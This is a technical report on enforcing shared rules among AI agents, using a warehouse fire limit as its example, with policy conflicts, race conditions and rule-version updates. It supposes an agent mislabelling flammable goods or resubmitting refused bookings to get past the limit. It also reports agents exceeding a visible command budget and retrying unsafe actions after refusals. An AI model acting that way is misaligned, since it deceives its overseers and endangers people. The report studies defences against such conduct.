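Suppose firm B has ordered two pallets of alcohol-based disinfectant. B's own rule requires its agent to accept the delivery at the warehouse by 18:00 today. The warehouse already holds 9 flammable pallets, and the limit is 10.

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give an exact test for such cases. A prohibition contradicts an obligation or a permission if all of these hold:

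- At least one agent and one action fall under both rules.
- The conditions of both rules can be true together.
- The periods in which the rules apply overlap.

| | B's rule | Warehouse limit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | B's agent | Every agent | B's agent |
| Action | Accept the disinfectant | Store flammable goods | Store the disinfectant |
| Condition | 2 pallets arrive | The total would exceed 10 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
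| Time | Today until 18:00 | Every day | Today until 18:00 |
| Demand | Must | Must not | None |

If any of the first four rows had no overlap, B's agent could obey both rules. With 8 flammable pallets in the building, for example, the delivery would bring the total to exactly 10. Whether the same two rules contradict each other can therefore change from one day to the next.

The test also covers actions that one rule permits and another forbids, but these conflicts are less serious than those between an obligation and a prohibition. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, cites an earlier analysis that makes this distinction. An agent doesn't have to use a permission, so it can follow both rules by not acting. If one rule requires an action and another forbids it, the agent will break a rule whatever it does.

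The "action" row hides a difficulty. B's rule mentions accepting a delivery, while the limit mentions storing flammable goods, so software that only compares the wording would find no overlap. It also needs to know that accepting a delivery includes storing it and that this disinfectant is flammable. Vasconcelos and colleagues have people write such links down as "domain axioms". In one of their examples, a permission to move around an area contradicts a ban on flying, because flying is the only way to get around. They acknowledge that collecting all the relevant links is hard in practice. (If B and the company disagree about whether the disinfectant is flammable, they have a dispute about a fact, which needs a different remedy.)

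Delegation can also create contradictions. Suppose B's agent passes the delivery to a haulier's agent, and the haulier forbids its agents to handle chemicals. B's agent was under no such ban, but the haulier's agent now has a duty it is forbidden to carry out.

### Finding contradictions in advance

Software looks for contradictions before any booking by comparing the rules in pairs and searching for values that satisfy both rules' conditions. For the disinfectant, the unknown value is *n*, the number of flammable pallets already in the building, which ranges from 0 to 10. The rules contradict if *n* + 2 > 10, which happens when *n* is 9 or 10. With a check last week, B could have learned that its rule would be impossible to follow on a nearly full day and reserved the space early.

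An agent can sometimes still act when rules overlap. In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, two rules cover placing a sensor on a map with coordinates X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must place the sensor within | 10 to 50 | 5 to 45 |
| No agent may place it within | 5 to 60 | 15 to 40 |
| Overlap | 10 to 50 | 15 to 40 |

The test reports a contradiction, but if the duty is to place one sensor anywhere in the required area, the agent can satisfy both rules by choosing the point (20, 10). In *Norm Refinement*, Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues therefore look at all the actions that would fulfil a duty. They call the duty strongly consistent if the other rules allow every one of these actions, weakly consistent if they allow at least one, and inconsistent if they allow none. B's duty would be weakly consistent if its agent could accept the disinfectant on any day this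 week and there was room on Thursday, but the agent has to accept it today by 18:00 and can't choose another day.

In a system with several owners, someone also has to be able to see the rules. B won't want to show its competitors a rule that reveals when its supplies arrive. If the company publishes the shared rules, B can check its own against them without disclosing them.

But private checks miss contradictions between different firms' rules. Suppose the building will be empty on Friday and each of the three firms requires its agent to store 4 flammable pallets that day. Each duty is within the limit of 10, so every firm's check passes, but the duties total 12 pallets. Even a checker with access to every rule would miss this if it compared each duty with the limit separately. The firms could have their agents reserve space for known duties as early as possible, so that the shared count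 shows the shortage.

Comparing pairs takes little work, since a set of 30 rules has only 435 pairs. But rules and circumstances change, and *Norm Refinement* reports an earlier argument by Kollingbaum and Norman that, even in simple settings, nobody can guarantee an agent will stay free of conflicts. The firms also need to agree in advance on what happens when rules contradict each other despite the checks.

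### Which rule gives way

When laws contradict each other, lawyers have long followed the one from the higher authority, the more specific one or the later one. Software can also let every prohibition win, or leave the parties to negotiate. These methods give different answers for B's disinfectant.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition wins | Refuse | B's duty stays unmet |
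| The higher authority wins | Refuse, if the firms have ranked the shared rules above their own | Gives no answer when A's rule contradicts B's, because the firms are equals |
| The more specific rule wins | Unclear | A firm can gain an advantage by writing narrower rules |
| The later rule wins | Accept, if B wrote its rule after the limit | Favours whoever edits last |
| Negotiation | Whatever the parties agree | Takes time and may fail |

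Specificity gives a clear answer only when one rule covers part of what the other covers and nothing else. For example, a rule about paint thinner is more specific than an otherwise identical rule about all flammable goods. B's rule is narrower than the limit in the goods and date it covers, but it applies however full the building is, whereas the limit applies only when the building would be too full. Each rule covers cases that the other doesn't, so neither is strictly more specific.

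Letting the later rule win would be dangerous when the earlier rule is a safety limit, because B could override the limit by saving its own rule again. It makes more sense when the same people made both rules. If the firms agree in June to share spaces equally, they probably mean to replace the first-come, first-served rule they adopted in March.

Vasconcelos and colleagues let the people running a system choose which principle applies to which kinds of rules. If they haven't chosen one for a pair of conflicting rules, the older rule takes priority. In earlier work, the researchers always restricted the prohibition, to leave agents as many choices as possible, whereas FORGE gives prohibitions priority. Neither default suits every rule. A fire limit should override a duty to accept goods, but a duty to report a leak should override a ban on sharing information about other firms' goods.

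When two rules contradict, Vasconcelos and colleagues remove only the part of the losing rule that overlaps with the winning one. If the duty to place the sensor wins, the ban shrinks to two strips, with X from 5 up to 10 and from 50 up to 60. If someone later deletes the duty, the ban must return to its original size. The software therefore keeps a history of the rule set, so it can go back to the state before it added the duty and then add all the later rules again.

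Narrowing a rule automatically can have bad results, as the paper's rescue example shows. A commander must evacuate stranded aid workers by helicopter, but a rule forbids helicopters to fly in bad weather. The software can remove the contradiction by making an exception for a flight to the workers' exact location, but the helicopter would still be flying in bad weather. Another team could fly safely, but only if the commander may share intelligence about the area, which another rule forbids. The software can also make an exception to that rule, allowing the commander to share this one piece of information with one contact. The paper sensibly leaves the choice between the two exceptions to the commander.

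Automatic narrowing can also produce too many rules. In the worst case, a new rule contradicts every existing rule, and each condition in an existing rule creates another version of the new one. With 10 existing rules of 5 conditions each, the new rule could split into 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly 10 million. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice and suggest setting an upper limit. Researchers are still proposing other methods, such as those in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2025), which are intended to keep the most important and relevant rules when several conflict.

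The three firms hardly need anything this elaborate. They could agree that the fire limit overrides every other rule, that the other shared rules override a firm's own, and that a later shared rule replaces an earlier one on the same subject. People would negotiate any conflicts this order doesn't settle. Everyone could then work out in advance that the engine will refuse B's disinfectant.

### When a duty goes unmet

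The refusal keeps the building within its limit, but two pallets of disinfectant are still on a lorry and B's agent still has a duty to accept them. If the log contains only "deny: 9 + 2 = 11, above the limit of 10", the matter looks closed.

When an agent fails to carry out a duty by its deadline, the breach is easy to overlook because, unlike a broken ban, it leaves no event to find. Under the definition that Vasconcelos and colleagues use, a system complies with its rules only if every expired obligation has a matching action. Software could run this check at 18:00 and find that nobody had accepted the disinfectant, but only if someone had recorded the duty.

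The booking service doesn't know B's own rules, so B's agent should include an identifier for the duty in its proposal. The identifier doesn't have to reveal the supplier or the price. The records should then show:

- the refused proposal, with the usual fields of a decision record
- the identifier of the duty and its deadline
- the principle that settled the contradiction, here "the fire limit beats every other rule"
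- the status of the duty ("unmet") and the person at B who has to deal with it
- the eventual outcome, such as a new delivery date

The shared log must include the first three entries. B can keep the last two in its own log unless the shared agreement requires otherwise.

B's logistics manager should hear about the refusal immediately, while the lorry can still turn round, and then has to tell the supplier. The warehouse manager also needs to know, because a lorry full of disinfectant waiting in the yard is a fire risk even though it doesn't count towards the limit. Firms A and C need to know only if B wants to ask them for a space.

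*Norm Refinement* describes three ways to make a duty possible when a ban prevents it: narrow the ban, add a permission that overrides it, or widen the duty so that other actions fulfil it. Its example is a laboratory that has promised to analyse a company's data and keep it confidential. A free computing service would require the laboratory to publish the data, and a commercial service would cost more than the contract allows. Software can identify these obstacles, but only the company can lift the confidentiality clause or increase the budget.

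When the rule is a fire limit, the firms should reject the first two options, since both would put an eleventh pallet in the building. B can still widen its own duty to "today or tomorrow, here or at another approved warehouse". It could also remove one of its own pallets of solvent first, for a total of 8 + 2 = 10. If B and the supplier accept a partial delivery, the warehouse could instead take one of the two pallets now, for a total of 9 + 1 = 10.

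Until B's manager changes or suspends the duty, B's agent still has an instruction it can't follow. It might keep resubmitting the booking, or describe the disinfectant as something else to get the booking accepted. The refusal should therefore include an instruction for the agent to stop and refer the matter to its owner.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together, each with its own language model, tools and permissions.

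The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess how it might affect their operations, and establish "ongoing visibility and assurance". According to TechInformed, it also warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and recommends starting with low-risk tasks. In the warehouse, B could let its agent book cardboard for a few months before letting it book solvents.

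The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent. For repetitive work, they suggest other solutions, including reducing or eliminating low-value tasks. If the three firms make only a few flammable bookings a week, a shared calendar and phone calls to a warehouse manager might be safer and cheaper than three agents and a policy engine.

Each firm can follow this advice on its own, but that won't give the three a common way to decide between B's delivery and the fire limit. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative could eventually help with shared technical formats. The firms would still have to negotiate who may change the limit and whose rule takes priority, and write that into their contract.

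## Enforcing shared limits when agents act at the same time

Even after the firms agree that the fire limit overrides every other rule, the booking service can break it by accident. Suppose the service has reserved nine of the ten spaces for flammable goods on 12 November, and the agents of firms A and B each request one within the same second.

| Step | What happens | Spaces reserved |
|---|---|---|
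| 1 | The policy engine checks A's request: 9 + 1 = 10, allow | 9 |
| 2 | The policy engine checks B's request: 9 + 1 = 10, allow | 9 |
| 3 | The booking service writes A's reservation | 10 |
| 4 | The booking service writes B's reservation | 11 |

Eleven pallets arrive, even though both agents asked permission and the engine's arithmetic was right both times. B's booking is another case of stale authorization, like the overspent team credits, because the count had changed after the engine used it to allow the booking. Each decision record looks correct on its own. A database that checks only for two writes to the same entry would also miss the conflict, because the two bookings are separate entries. Peng and Wu trace the conflict to the rule, since A's booking changes a number that the engine has already used to decide B's.

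A faster policy engine makes the gap between check and commit shorter but doesn't close it, and a human approval can stretch it to hours. Suppose A's booking needs the warehouse manager's approval. She receives the request at 9:00, when nine spaces are reserved, and approves it at 11:00. If B took the tenth space at 10:00, her approval is stale. (A new rule-set version can make an approval stale too.)

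### Why agents can't just watch the count

A simpler approach would be to show every agent the current count and tell it to stop at ten. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this with live language models. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 commands on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. Each arrangement had five runs.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
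|---|---|
| No enforcement | 5 of 5 |
| Agents can see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29. But a race between three agents could explain only a command or two over the limit, so most of the excess came from agents continuing past it. These agents also belonged to one team with one goal, and rival firms' agents would have less reason to stay within the limit.

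An earlier version of the enforcement had no effect because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the shell commands that the budget limited. The warehouse could make the same mistake by counting booking requests instead of pallets. The study is small, and its only author works for a company, Tote AI. But the remedy, a check outside the agents that refuses the eleventh pallet, hardly depends on the exact numbers.

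### What counts as a correct result

The booking service doesn't have to handle requests one at a time, but the result should look as if it had. Peng and Wu call this property policy-state serializability. The "policy state" is whatever the rules need to know, here the number of reserved spaces. The service has the property if someone can put all the finished requests in an order that meets these conditions:

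- If one request finished before another began, it comes first.
- Every "allow" and every "deny" is what the rules give for the state just before that request.
- Each allowed action takes effect at its place in the order, and refused actions have no effect.
- The order produces the same actions and the same final state as what really happened.

In symbols, if S₁ is the state before the first request, then for each request *i*:

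decision *i* = rules(request *i*, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ with the action applied if the decision is "allow", and Sᵢ if it is "deny"

With nine spaces reserved, there are two orders to try.

| Order | First request | Second request | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allow: 9 + 1 = 10 | Deny: 10 + 1 = 11 | The service allowed B |
| B, then A | Allow: 9 + 1 = 10 | Deny: 10 + 1 = 11 | The service allowed A |

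Neither order would produce two bookings, so the result is wrong. If the service had allowed either firm to book and refused the other, the result would match one of the orders. The property doesn't determine which firm should get the space, but it does rule out needless refusals, such as refusing both firms when a space is free.

### How MasuGate closes the gap

MasuGate is Peng and Wu's prototype for enforcing this property. It relies on a "provider", the trusted component that holds the facts and carries out the actions, which in the warehouse is the booking service. The provider declares in advance which shared facts each rule reads and each action changes. It gives these facts names called scopes, such as "flammable spaces on 12 November". MasuGate would then handle A's booking for 12 to 14 November like this:

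1. It puts the request into a standard form, with A's verified identity and the proposal number.
2. It works out the scopes. The fire limit reads the count for each of the three days and the booking changes the same counts, so there are three.
3. It locks those scopes. B's request for 12 November has to wait, but C can still book cardboard.
4. It applies the rules to the current counts, which it gets from the booking service and not from A's agent.
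5. If the rules allow the booking, it writes the reservation before releasing the locks. If they refuse it, it records the refusal and changes nothing else.
6. It releases the locks and tells A's agent the result. The agent never receives a permission that it could use later.

When B's turn comes, the count is already ten and MasuGate refuses. Peng and Wu prove that the result is always serializable if the declared scopes cover every fact the rules read and every fact the actions read or change. The proof orders requests by when each one committed or was refused. The facts could not have changed between a request's check and that moment, so the decision fits its place in the order.

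Peng and Wu acknowledge that the techniques are old. A programmer could get the same protection by writing the fire limit into the booking software, inside a database transaction, but every change to the rule would then require changing that software. Peng and Wu compared the two approaches on five changes to a budget rule, such as adding a limit per agent or extending the period from 24 hours to 7 days. The built-in version needed 22 changed lines of trusted code, while MasuGate needed 4, plus 18 lines of policy text. The total is the same, but most of MasuGate's changes are in the policy text, which rival firms can read without understanding the booking software. Line counts are only a rough measure of the work involved.

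### Locks, rechecks, holds and reservations

MasuGate's locks usually last only a moment, but requests that need approval are harder to handle. Suppose A's request for the tenth space waits two hours for the manager, who then approves it. During those two hours, B asks for a space for flammable goods and C wants to book space for cardboard.

| Method | A's booking | B's request | C's cardboard |
|---|---|---|---|
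| Global lock, kept throughout | Goes ahead | Waits two hours, then fails | Waits two hours |
| Recheck at commit | Fails despite the approval | Succeeds | Goes ahead |
| Hold on the flammable count | Goes ahead | Waits two hours, then fails | Goes ahead |
| Reservation of one space | Goes ahead | Fails immediately | Goes ahead |

All four methods keep the building within its ten-pallet limit, but they differ in who waits and whose work is wasted. A reservation suits the warehouse best because B learns at once that it must look elsewhere. Reservations work only for things that agents can use up, such as spaces or money. If the manager's decision depends on something else, such as whether the sprinklers are working, a hold can stop others from changing that fact while she decides.

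A drawback of reservations is that if the manager says no, the space becomes free again after B has already left. A could also keep rivals out by filing requests it doesn't intend to complete, so the firms should limit how many spaces can await approval and for how long.

Salas's protocol uses rechecking. If anything that a proposal depended on has changed, the central service rejects the proposal and the agent has to run again. Rerunning is quick for a program that takes milliseconds, but a language model may have to repeat minutes of work. Locking a fact while the agent thinks would be worse, because every other agent that needs the fact would have to wait those minutes too. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that the classical methods were designed for transactions that finish quickly. MasuGate partly avoids the problem by locking nothing until the agent has made its request.

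### What a recheck should compare

A recheck can test either whether anything has changed or whether the rule still allows the action. If B only corrects a phone number on its reservation, the first kind of check may refuse A's booking although the count is still nine. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of check on sixteen computing operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, in a PostgreSQL database. Another program changed the data just before each action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless.

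| Check | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | None |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | None |
| Do the action's conditions still hold? | 0% | None |

The third check looks clearly best, but it depends on people listing the right conditions. In a separate test, the researchers added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, and the third check let all five through. The other two checks stopped three but missed two, including a used-up quota, because the relevant fact was in a different table.

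The check and the write also have to happen as a single step. When the researchers introduced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. With randomly timed changes, the rate was at most 0.2%. Stale authorization may therefore be rare enough for ordinary testing to miss, but even rare violations matter for a fire limit.

Explaining a refusal also reduces unsafe retries. In tests, agents told only that the record's version had changed tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases, compared with 1.6% when they were told the failed condition and its current value. These were small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger ones, but telling B's agent that all ten spaces are reserved takes almost no extra work.

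### How MasuGate performed

In their main test, Peng and Wu attempted 256 transfers against one team budget that could cover 50. They repeated the test with five random seeds and averaged the results.

| Method | Transfers committed |
|---|---|
| Check first, then act | 79.4 |
| Cedar, with the budget figure supplied in the request | 80.8 |
| Global lock | 50 |
| Rule built into a database transaction | 50 |
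| MasuGate | 50 |

Cedar, a policy language and engine, correctly evaluated the figures it received, but Peng and Wu's setup didn't protect those figures between the decision and the transfer. Any engine connected that way would have the same problem. The test is good evidence that this gap matters, but it doesn't show that MasuGate is more accurate than a simple lock.

MasuGate's advantage over a global lock is speed, but it is faster only when each action takes some time. Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the transfers involved no extra work, MasuGate handled 88.9 a second, 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the global lock handled 52.7. The warehouse makes a few hundred bookings a month, so a global lock would be fast enough for everything except approvals.

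In the approval test, one transfer in ten waited a second for a simulated manager while other transfers competed for the same budget. The last two columns show how much unrelated work finished during that second.

| Method | Approvals that became stale | Unrelated work, 8 teams | Unrelated work, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock, kept throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, released and rechecked | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
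| MasuGate, rechecking | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservation | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The 100% in the first column of figures doesn't estimate how often approvals go stale in a real company, because the test always had a competitor take the budget first. Rechecking prevented overspending but discarded every approval. With 64 teams, even MasuGate's better methods left most unrelated work unfinished, which Peng and Wu attribute to queues in the prototype and its database.

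The last experiment simulated 256 purchases. Each had to stay within a daily cost limit, a team budget and a stock limit, and some also needed approval. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Omnigent and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, two existing tools for governing agents.

| Tool | Purchases committed | Valid purchases | Approvals that became stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 2.6 of 14.2 |
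| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 19.2 of 20.8 |
| MasuGate, rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 4.4 |
| MasuGate, reservation | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 13.8 |

Microsoft (2026) advertises policy enforcement in under a millisecond, but that speed doesn't help if a purchase then waits a second for approval. The toolkit's own cost control checked and charged the daily cost in one step, and no user exceeded the daily limit. The invalid purchases exceeded the team budget or the stock, which Peng and Wu's setup checked first and updated later. With Omnigent, purchases exceeded all three kinds of limit.

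Peng and Wu built MasuGate, designed the tests and decided how to connect the rival tools. They acknowledge that the rival tools' protection depends on how a company integrates them with its database, so a more careful integration might do much better. Scripts made every purchase, with no language model involved. This is a reasonable way to test a race condition, since a database handles requests the same way whoever sends them, but it doesn't show how agents would react to refusals or whether they would try to get around them.

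The guarantee also fails if the provider leaves out a scope, or if the warehouse company's staff can add pallets through an administration screen that bypasses the locks.

### When no database holds the whole count

So far, one booking service has kept the count. Suppose an insurer now covers at most ten flammable pallets across two warehouses, which belong to different companies and have separate databases. Nine spaces are in use when the connection between the warehouses fails. Each booking service still has nine on record, so both could book the tenth space. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, has the same problem, because its quotas apply within one database and separate regional copies keep separate counts.

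Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no protocol can avoid this problem. While the connection is down, the first warehouse can't tell whether the second has taken the last space. If both are still allowed to use that space, they could both take it. The companies can either refuse bookings until the connection returns or divide the spaces beforehand, for example six for one and four for the other.

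Fixed shares are safe but wasteful. If the first warehouse fills its six spaces and the second uses only one of its four, three spaces stay empty. The second can transfer a space, but it has to subtract the space from its own share before the first adds it. This order keeps the total from exceeding ten, but if the connection fails between the two steps, neither warehouse can use the space until someone completes or cancels the transfer.

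Lost replies cause a further problem. Zhu and Wang give the example of an owner who authorises two payments, one for each of two workers:

1. The second worker makes its payment.
2. The first worker sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the software assumes that the payment failed and gives the unspent authority to the second worker.
4. The second worker makes another payment.
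5. The first worker's payment goes through after all, which makes three.

A slow payment looks the same as a failed one, so no timeout is long enough to be safe. The software should count the money as spent until the receiving service confirms the outcome or guarantees that the request can no longer take effect. If neither happens, the owner has to write off that part of the budget.

This requires help from the outside service. *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, accepts two kinds of service for retries and recovery: those that can record the approval and carry out the action in a single transaction, and those that reliably recognise a repeated request and return the original result without acting twice. Even then, the owner can't always stop an action it has approved. *Matoi* (2026) describes a pilot with the code-hosting site GitHub in which withdrawing permission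 locally can't recall a request that the software has already sent.

Zheng and colleagues measured a related gap by keeping permissions in a separate service. When they timed changes to fall between the permission check and the write, 9.1% of actions were unsafe, compared with at most 0.5% under random timing. MasuGate doesn't close this gap. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget before contacting an outside service and settling the reservation afterwards, but they leave the design and testing to future work.

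Cancelling the extra action later is a weaker remedy. The warehouse can send an eleventh pallet back, but the building was over its limit while the pallet was inside. Some actions also can't be reversed, so a payment may be refundable but a secret stays disclosed.

Zhu and Wang support their design with proofs, automated checks of small cases and crash tests on two processes. They assume that the databases and the software controlling the budget are run honestly, which is a strong assumption when the companies compete. A company with a share of six could secretly accept seven pallets. Fixed shares do make this easier to audit, because the insurer can check each warehouse against its own share without showing either company the other's bookings.

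*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an airline seeks rooms for stranded passengers from three hotels that keep their terms secret from one another. Each hotel has to set rooms aside before its agent confirms them, because a signed record of the conversation doesn't keep a room free. The study explicitly makes no claim of a measured benefit from sharing the record.

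If the two warehouse companies can agree on one service to hold the insurer's count, they avoid most of these problems. But a warehouse that loses its connection to that service has to stop accepting flammable goods, even if nine of the ten spaces are empty.

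## Changing the rules while agents are working

Locks and reservations protect the count of pallets while the limit stays the same, but the limit can change. Suppose the fire brigade tells the warehouse company on 3 November to lower the flammables limit from 10 pallets to 8, starting at 06:00 on 10 November. Version 2 of the rule set differs from version 1 only in this number. When version 2 takes effect, some agents will be halfway through a booking, and the building may already hold nine flammable pallets.

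### From publication to retirement

The limit exists in several places. The booking service applies it to reservations, and a tablet at the loading door keeps a copy so that staff can admit pallets when the network is slow. The three agents also keep copies, which they use for planning. Version 2 has to replace version 1 in all of them:

1. The company publishes version 2 with its number, its start time, the number of the version it replaces, and a signature.
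2. The file travels to the booking service, the tablet and the agents.
3. Each of them acknowledges it by sending back a hash of the rules it has loaded.
4. At 06:00 on the booking service's clock, version 2 becomes active and applies to every new request.
5. Version 1 retires when no unfinished work depends on it. An archive keeps the text, because old decision records refer to it.

The signature shows who issued version 2, but version 1 also has a valid signature. Anyone could bring back the limit of 10 by sending out version 1 again, so each recipient must also refuse any version older than the one it has. If the company later wants the old limit back, it should publish that limit as version 3.

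If no acknowledgement arrives, the company doesn't know whether the tablet has version 2. With a week's notice, someone can walk to the loading door and look, but an emergency change leaves no time for that.

The limit can hold even if the agents never update their copies. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that new rules take effect at a shared enforcement point without any change to the agents, their prompts or their models. Firm A's agent might still plan around a limit of 10, but the only effect would be wasted planning. However, a tablet that admits pallets by itself is a second enforcement point, so both it and the booking service need version 2.

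### How long an old rule can survive

The company can send version 2 to the tablet, or the tablet can check for the latest version at regular intervals. Sending is faster, but the company needs a complete list of recipients, and a tablet that misses the message keeps the old rule. With regular checks, a tablet that fails to get the update can get it the next time, but checking every 60 seconds takes 1,440 requests a day, even when nothing has changed.

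Suppose the tablet fetches every 60 seconds, the reply takes 2 seconds, and the tablet reuses each decision for 30 seconds to save time. An urgent version 2 comes out at the worst possible moment:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The tablet fetches version 1, and the company publishes version 2 an instant later |
| 14:01:00 | The tablet asks again |
| Just before 14:01:02 | The tablet allows a pallet under version 1 and saves the decision |
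| 14:01:02 | Version 2 arrives |
| 14:01:32 | The saved decision expires |

The longest time that the old rule can survive is therefore:

fetch interval + delivery delay + lifetime of a saved decision = 60 + 2 + 30 = 92 seconds

Other arrangements give different limits.

| Arrangement | Longest survival of the old rule |
|---|---|
| Fetching every 60 seconds | 92 seconds |
| The same, if one fetch fails | 152 seconds |
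| The same without failures, and the tablet discards saved decisions when a new version arrives | 62 seconds |
| Sending, if the message arrives | 32 seconds |
| Sending, if the message gets lost | No limit |
| Sending, with fetching as a backup | 32 seconds, or 92 if the message gets lost |

Using both methods adds little overhead and removes the worst case. Discarding saved decisions is also easy and cuts 30 seconds without adding traffic.

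These delays matter mainly for urgent changes. If a change is announced a week ahead, the tablet can load version 2 early and switch at 06:00 by its own clock, so the remaining error comes from the clock and from decisions saved just before 06:00. A manager's approval also counts as a saved decision, so if A can use a 9:00 approval until 17:00, the last term in the formula is eight hours instead of 30 seconds.

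A version check at commit removes most of this delay. Each approval includes the rule version it was issued under, and the booking service compares that with the version now in force before it writes the reservation. An approval from version 1 then fails as soon as the service has switched, however long the tablet or an agent has held it. For reservations, the time the old rule stays in effect after the switch falls from 92 seconds to zero. The check doesn't help at the loading door if the tablet lets a pallet in without contacting the service.

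The check and the write must happen as one step, as with the count. A system like MasuGate could lock the version number during each booking, along with the other shared facts.

### Harm from mixing two versions

Two sets of rules can each be safe while a mixture of them is dangerous. Suppose that under version 1 the booking service checks each product's safety sheet, and the door admits any pallet with a reservation. Version 2 moves the check to the door, where staff can also read the label. Both versions check every pallet once. But if the booking service switches before the door does, nobody checks the pallets that are booked and admitted between the two switches. If the door switches first, some pallets are checked twice, which only wastes time.

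*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in a computer network. An entry switch distributes traffic among three filters. The network must block guests and unknown users, but not students and staff, from using SSH to log in to other computers remotely.

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Unknown users and guests, blocks SSH | Unknown users, blocks SSH |
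| Filter 2 | Students, allows everything | Guests, blocks SSH |
| Filter 3 | Staff, allows everything | Students and staff, allows everything |

If the operator changes the entry switch first, guests' traffic goes to filter 2 while it still allows everything, so guests can use SSH. If the operator changes filter 2 first, the filter blocks students. One safe order is to move the students, wait until filter 2 has processed the traffic already on its way, change filter 2, and then move the guests. Finding a safe order is laborious even with four devices, and for some changes none exists. Switching all the devices at the same instant doesn't solve the problem, because a packet (a small unit of data) may pass the entry switch before the change and reach a filter after it.

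Their solution guarantees that each packet follows either the old configuration or the new one, never a mixture. The entry switch stamps every packet with a version number, and each device applies only the rules for that number. The operator first loads the new rules into the filters, where they have no effect yet because no packet has the new stamp. Once all the filters are ready, the entry switch starts stamping packets with the new number. A stricter guarantee keeps all the packets in a connection on the same version.

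In the warehouse, the booking service could stamp each task with the current rule version when it starts. A task stamped 1 would have its safety sheet checked at booking, and a task stamped 2 would have it checked at the door, even if both ran on the same morning.

Reitblatt and colleagues prove that if a property of packets' paths holds under both configurations, it also holds throughout the change. They confirmed this result with proof-checking software. An operator can therefore check just the two configurations, without checking mixtures of them. However, the proof covers only the paths of individual packets, and a pallet limit applies to a total. Suppose the new limit is 8 flammable pallets and the building already holds 8. The service refuses a ninth to a task with stamp 2, but a task with stamp 1 can still bring in two more. The building then holds 10 pallets, even though each task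 followed a single version of the rules. Stamps are a good way to change a procedure with several steps, but for a shared limit, the booking service should switch to the new number for all tasks at once.

Stamping also leaves the operator with two sets of rules, and someone has to decide when to delete the old one. Sukapuram and Barua (2023) point out in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates* that the basic method doesn't specify how to detect that the last packet under the old rules has left the network. This is easier in the warehouse, because the booking service can count unfinished tasks with stamp 1 and retire the old version when the count reaches zero. An agent that waits forever for a supplier's email would keep the count above zero, so old tasks also need a final deadline.

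### Waiting for a quiet moment

The alternative is to let the old work finish before changing anything. *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) presents a model for changing a distributed program while it runs. The model separates general rules for changing the program's structure from the details of what each part does, and aims to leave the system consistent with as little disturbance as possible. Changes wait until the affected parts have no unfinished exchanges and won't start new ones, but the rest of the program can keep running.

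The warehouse could stop taking flammable bookings at 05:00 on 10 November, let the unfinished ones complete, switch to version 2 of the rules at 06:00 and then resume taking them. C could book cardboard throughout. No flammable booking would be handled under two versions, and nobody would have to maintain both.

The pause lasts as long as the slowest task. A booking that needs a manager's approval could take two hours, and one badly behaved agent could delay everyone. The service must therefore be allowed to cancel any unfinished tasks at 06:00 and tell the owners. Pausing is probably the best method for three firms with a few hundred bookings a month, because an hour's pause before dawn disrupts almost nothing. A busy system with no quiet period would have to use stamps.

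### Old code that keeps running

A component may keep running version 1 even after it has acknowledged version 2. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this with "skills", which are packages of instructions or code that an agent can reuse. One skill packs a folder for publication. Its old version also packed hidden version-control files that should have stayed private, and an update fixed this.

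The researchers installed updates and had agents use the skills again. They compared three ways of finding the code: looking it up again, reusing a reference saved before the update, and checking the saved reference before using it. In all 36 runs just after an update, the records listed the new version as selected. The old code ran anyway in 12 of those runs and did harm in six of those 12. In the packaging example, the requested document was present and correct, so anyone who checked only for the document would have missed the private file beside it.

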